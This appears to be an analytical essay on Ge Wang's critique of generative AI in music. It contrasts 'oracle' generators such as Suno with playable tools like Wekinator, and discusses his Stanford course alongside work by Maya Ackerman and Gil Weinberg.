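A machine passes the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950 if people cannot tell its side of a conversation from a human's. Wang told Stanford HAI in 2023 that this kind of comparison had been the dominant measure of progress in AI for 50 years, and he cited chess, image generation and ChatGPT. He says people who never question the measure fall into the "Turing trap". On the Stanford Engineering podcast, he attributed the phrase to unnamed others.

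The trap matters for music because the measure covers only the result. A generator succeeds if listeners cannot tell its songs from human ones, and the fact that nobody had to sing or play seems like a further advantage. A better violin would score nothing, because it makes no music until somebody learns to play it.

In Stanford HAI's *Humans in the Loop* (2019), Wang accepts that some work, such as manufacturing, clerical work and driving, is judged by its results, and that people care mostly about cost, speed and safety there. His diagnosis explains the behavior of researchers better than that of customers, because someone who enjoys a Suno song may not care whether it could pass for human work.

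### Tools and oracles

In the same essay, Wang describes a "Big Red Button", a system that delivers an answer and hides how it got there. His example is software that repaints a photograph in the style of a famous painting. One picture, in the style of Munch's *The Scream*, shows a happy couple on vacation with a river of lava behind them. Wang says the software has captured the style, but all sense of meaning is gone.

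He finds three faults in such systems. Users who dislike the result have to start again with different input or modify the system itself. They have little control over details, such as how much of the style to apply. They also miss out on the process, which they may value as well as the product.

One of Wang's students proposed a program that would rewrite legal documents in plain language, with a slider for the amount of jargon. One end would give the original text and the other a very colloquial version. Wang thinks this small addition makes the program a tool, because people could experiment with it and learn from the versions in between.

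He also claims practical benefits. His former doctoral student Nick Bryan built a program that separates a recording into its instruments. The user draws rough marks on a picture of the sound to show where the voice, for example, is most prominent, then listens to the result and draws more. Wang wrote in a piece published by Stanford HAI that the program outperformed fully automated systems. That advantage may not have lasted, since automatic separation is now common in music software.

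Wang also suggests that a system with a human in the loop can do no worse than an automated one, because the person can always defer to the machine. But people do not always know when to defer, and they make the result worse when they overrule a correct one. His argument is stronger in music, where there is often no correct result.

### Training an instrument with Wekinator

Wang's main example of a tool is Wekinator, software by Rebecca Fiebrink, who was a graduate student with him at Princeton. It uses interactive machine learning, in which people train a small model with their own examples, hear the result and correct it.

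Suppose a student wants to play a synthesized violin by moving her hand in front of a camera. She decides that the height of her hand will control the pitch. She holds her hand low, chooses a note of 200 hertz (vibrations per second), and records the pair. Then she raises her hand and records a note of 800 hertz. Wekinator uses these pairs to train a small neural network, a program that learns from examples how one set of numbers relates to another.

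Next she switches the model from training to running and moves her hand freely. She gave no example for a hand halfway up, so the model estimates a pitch, perhaps near 500 hertz. She decides whether she likes it. If she would rather hold the low note until her hand passes the middle, she records the low note at middle height and trains the model again. She also decides when to stop, and she may change her mind along the way about what she wants.

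A simple formula could link one height to one pitch. Wekinator is more useful when a gesture changes many synthesizer settings at once, or when a player can recognize a quality but not define it. A student project at Stanford University used a piano to control an animation. The student trained the model on "tension", "brightness" and "density" by improvising passages that varied in each.

A prompt can contain only what a person can put into words, and Wang cites the philosopher Michael Polanyi's observation that we know more than we can tell. Wekinator lets people show what they mean by moving and listening. Someone who rewrites a Suno prompt after each disappointing song is also listening and correcting, but ends up with a recording, while a student using Wekinator ends up with an instrument that she still has to learn to play.

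Wang's own definition of the difference is less convincing. He writes that oracles give the right answers "but withhold an explanation", yet Wekinator's neural network gives no explanation for its guesses either. Wekinator is a tool because the student can get better at using it. She learns what it will do by playing it, much as a violinist can learn the violin without studying the physics of strings.

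### A course in useless things

Wang writes in *Teaching* that he taught "Music and AI" in the winters of 2023, 2024 and 2026. He calls it a critical-making course, in which students build things to question the technology they build with. For *Programming Etude #3* (2026), he told students "Absurd is good!" and had them use Wekinator to make three small systems for everyday life, including at least one expressive instrument.

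In his 2025 essay, Wang describes the task as building "useless things that are interesting to you". His example is auto-rizz.ck ("rizz" is slang for charm), which detects "seductive" glances and plays cheesy saxophone music. Matt, who built it, later wrote that it is easy to slip into thinking everything has to be productive. He was glad to have built something with no purpose, and he called the grade "more of an afterthought".

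Eighteen students presented Wekinator projects in Stanford University's *Final Deliverables* (2024). One project distorted the music when the listener slouched, another let its maker play notes by tapping their knuckles, and one student tried to make an instrument out of a cat. A classmate thought a system for controlling Minecraft was more fun because it didn't always work.

Wang hopes the course will also ease what he calls "AI FOMO", the fear of missing out on AI. He told Stanford HAI that music students wonder whether they should have studied deep learning, even if it never interested them, and that computer science students worry their research won't matter by the time they finish it. He thinks it helps students to learn about AI broadly and to work out what makes them happy apart from it. One master's student who worked in AI concluded that "AI is astoundingly competent today, but humans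 are astounding" after seeing how differently her classmates had used the same tool.

These comments are weak evidence, because students wrote them for a course and Wang chose which to quote. The course also suits a particular kind of person, since Wang (2024) asks in the syllabus, *Music and AI*, for at least a year or two of programming experience and at least ten hours of preparation a week. Eighteen Stanford students with an expert teacher may love Wekinator, but that doesn't show that the average Suno user would. Ocarina is better evidence that an instrument can reach millions of people, though none of them had to train a model to play it.

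### What students may generate

Wang seems to decide on generative tools one assignment at a time. In his *Critical Response #1* (2023), students assessed MusicLM, Google's text-to-music system, and considered whether it was "even a good idea". They could use ChatGPT to help write their responses as long as the viewpoint was their own.

He was stricter about the final project in winter 2026. Wang's *A Story of YOU* (2026) required students to write roughly 1,500 words of creative nonfiction about their lives that quarter, with "NO AI tools of any kind". He advised anyone who got stuck to take a walk or talk to a friend. The ban fits his belief that people discover what they mean through writing, but he did not ban AI in that quarter's programming assignments.

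The software for the course mostly avoids today's generative AI. Li and Wang (2024) describe it in *ChAI => Interactive AI Tools in ChucK* as a toolkit that "eschews the generative AI tools of today" in favor of interactive machine learning. They illustrate it with a joke about a "cave-person" who is not using generative AI.

However, students do generate music and poems. The 2024 syllabus includes the methods behind current generators and an assignment to build a generative music system, similar to the machine Wang once wanted to build but smaller. In Wang's *Programming Etude #1* (2026), students used a model of similarities between words to make experimental poems, one of which could be fully generated.

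In Wang's *Programming Project #2* (2026), students cut recordings into fragments of a second or less and built an instrument that responds to a live sound, such as a voice, by playing the most similar fragments. They could use other people's songs if they acknowledged them, and Wang did not tell them to get permission. A class exercise does far less harm than a commercial generator, but his objection to training without consent would be clearer if he said when using other people's music requires consent.

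Students can also study generators critically by using them. *AI in Music and Sound* (2025) describes a seminar that taught students to use text-to-audio tools and covered the tools' aesthetic and social problems. Those students practiced with software that many musicians will encounter, while Wang's students learn more about building their own tools.

### The pi-shaped person

Wang wants to train engineers who are "pi-shaped", like the letter π. One leg is expertise in a discipline, which for him was computer science. The other is knowledge of an area to apply it in, such as music or public health. The bar across the top is an "aesthetic lens", his term for the philosophical, artistic and moral understanding that connects the two. He told Stanford Engineering that he had added to an existing idea, and that the way to become pi-shaped is to study as broadly as possible, including a lot of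 history.

He expects everyone who uses AI, builds it or invests in it to reflect in a similar way, asking what they really want from it, whether it contributes to a world they want to live in, and whether it makes them the kind of people they want to be. This is good advice, but it relies heavily on individual character. A pi-shaped engineer at a company whose investors want a song generator may ask these questions and still have no say in what the company sells.

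### Room for generated art

When asked on the podcast whether something AI made with no human behind it counts as art, Wang said, "I don't know," and added that he might feel differently tomorrow. In the essay, he writes that he is "not philosophically in opposition to generative AI, even for artistic creation". He says he does not know what it would mean for AI to make art and barely understands what it means for humans to, so he is inclined to say that "there should be room for that, too".

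Wang also wants people to have room to labor "profusely, unenjoyably, illogically" on their own work. He hopes his daughter will know the joy of that process "with or without AI". This is much milder than the essay's title, which calls generated art the least imaginative use of AI.

But the two kinds of music-making may compete for the same resources. Investors are already funding generators, while people who make music by hand need teachers, time to practice and, if they want to earn a living from it, a paying audience. If Wang is right that generic music could replace artists, tolerating both kinds will not be enough to protect those artists, and he does not say what would.

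### Judging a particular tool

In his 2019 essay, Wang advises designers to value human agency, give people fine control, and build interfaces that extend what people can do. He adds that every situation has its own balance of automation and participation. This advice helps people designing new tools but gives few rules for judging existing ones.

Suno users can now rewrite a lyric or edit one section without starting over, which largely addresses Wang's first two complaints about Big Red Buttons. If one slider can turn a legal translator into a tool, Suno is a tool too. But neither would qualify under the stricter standard he later gave Feng, that a good tool requires practice. Wang needs to choose whether to judge a tool by what it lets people do or by what it requires of them.

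Whether the same program is a tool or an oracle may also depend on how someone uses it in a given session. *Musical Mirrors* (2026) describes a songwriter who used a language model as a sounding board. This could work, but the songwriter had to actively keep the model in that role. When that failed, the exchange could amplify the model's overconfident interpretation at the expense of what was emerging in the song.

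### Maya Ackerman's creative machines

Maya Ackerman, a computer scientist at Santa Clara University who also sings opera, disagrees with Wang about whether machines are creative. On the podcast SuperDataScience's *Creative Machines*, she said that systems like Midjourney and Suno make it "undeniable" that they are. She pointed to David Cope's program from the 1980s, which imitated Bach so well that listeners could not tell its music from his. Wang considers this kind of comparison a trap. Even when it shows that a machine's music is convincing, it doesn't show what people would gain from having the machine.

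Ackerman also wants critics to say clearly whether they are criticizing the product or the process. Wang can accept this, since much of his objection concerns the process. She also agrees with him in rejecting the idea of an "all-knowing oracle," which she calls ridiculous, and in wanting AI designed to make people more capable.

She is the chief executive of Wave AI, whose LyricStudio suggests lines to songwriters when they are stuck. She says the tool makes them better at writing with pen and paper, but she sells it and gave no measurements.

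Her best example is a friend, James Morgan, who wanted to write an Italian aria but played no instrument and spoke no Italian. She and her colleagues built him a system, trained on Puccini, that turned Italian lyrics into short vocal melodies. He used it to write an aria about a video game character riding a dragon. The system generated melodies on request, somewhat like an oracle, but Morgan still spent a couple of months making the piece. Such a partner suggests tunes, which a violin never does, but it does not deliver the whole song, as some services do. Such systems are not rare. Kim, Brade and colleagues (2026) analyzed 184 systems designed to make music live with people.

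### Generative models that people play

Gil Weinberg, who directs the music technology center at Georgia Tech, sounds a lot like Wang when he says, "Music should be played, not prompted." In November 2026 the university described HearMe, a songwriting app from his laboratory. Users play, sing and write their own lyrics, and the app offers rhymes, synonyms and other suggestions one line at a time. They can change a single word while the singing voice and accompaniment stay the same. The app also displays pitch and song structure to help them learn.

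HearMe fits Wang's 2019 principles well, and it requires more of its users than Suno does. Weinberg had never written or sung his own lyrics before he used it to make an album. But he was already a lifelong musician, and Georgia Tech reports no trial with beginners. In a useful trial, some beginners would use HearMe and others Suno for a few months, and then all of them would write a song without AI. The same test could check Ackerman's claim about LyricStudio.

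Two projects in UC San Diego's *Beyond the Song Generator* are closer to instruments. Tornike Karchkhadze and his colleagues built a system that generates an accompaniment while a musician plays. Zachary Novack worked on making generative models small and fast enough to respond to pitch and volume during a performance. In a performance with a cello, one model trained on whale sounds worked almost like an echo effect, with strange and imperfect responses. These models are generative but need a player, so Wang could have the instruments he wants without giving up generative AI.
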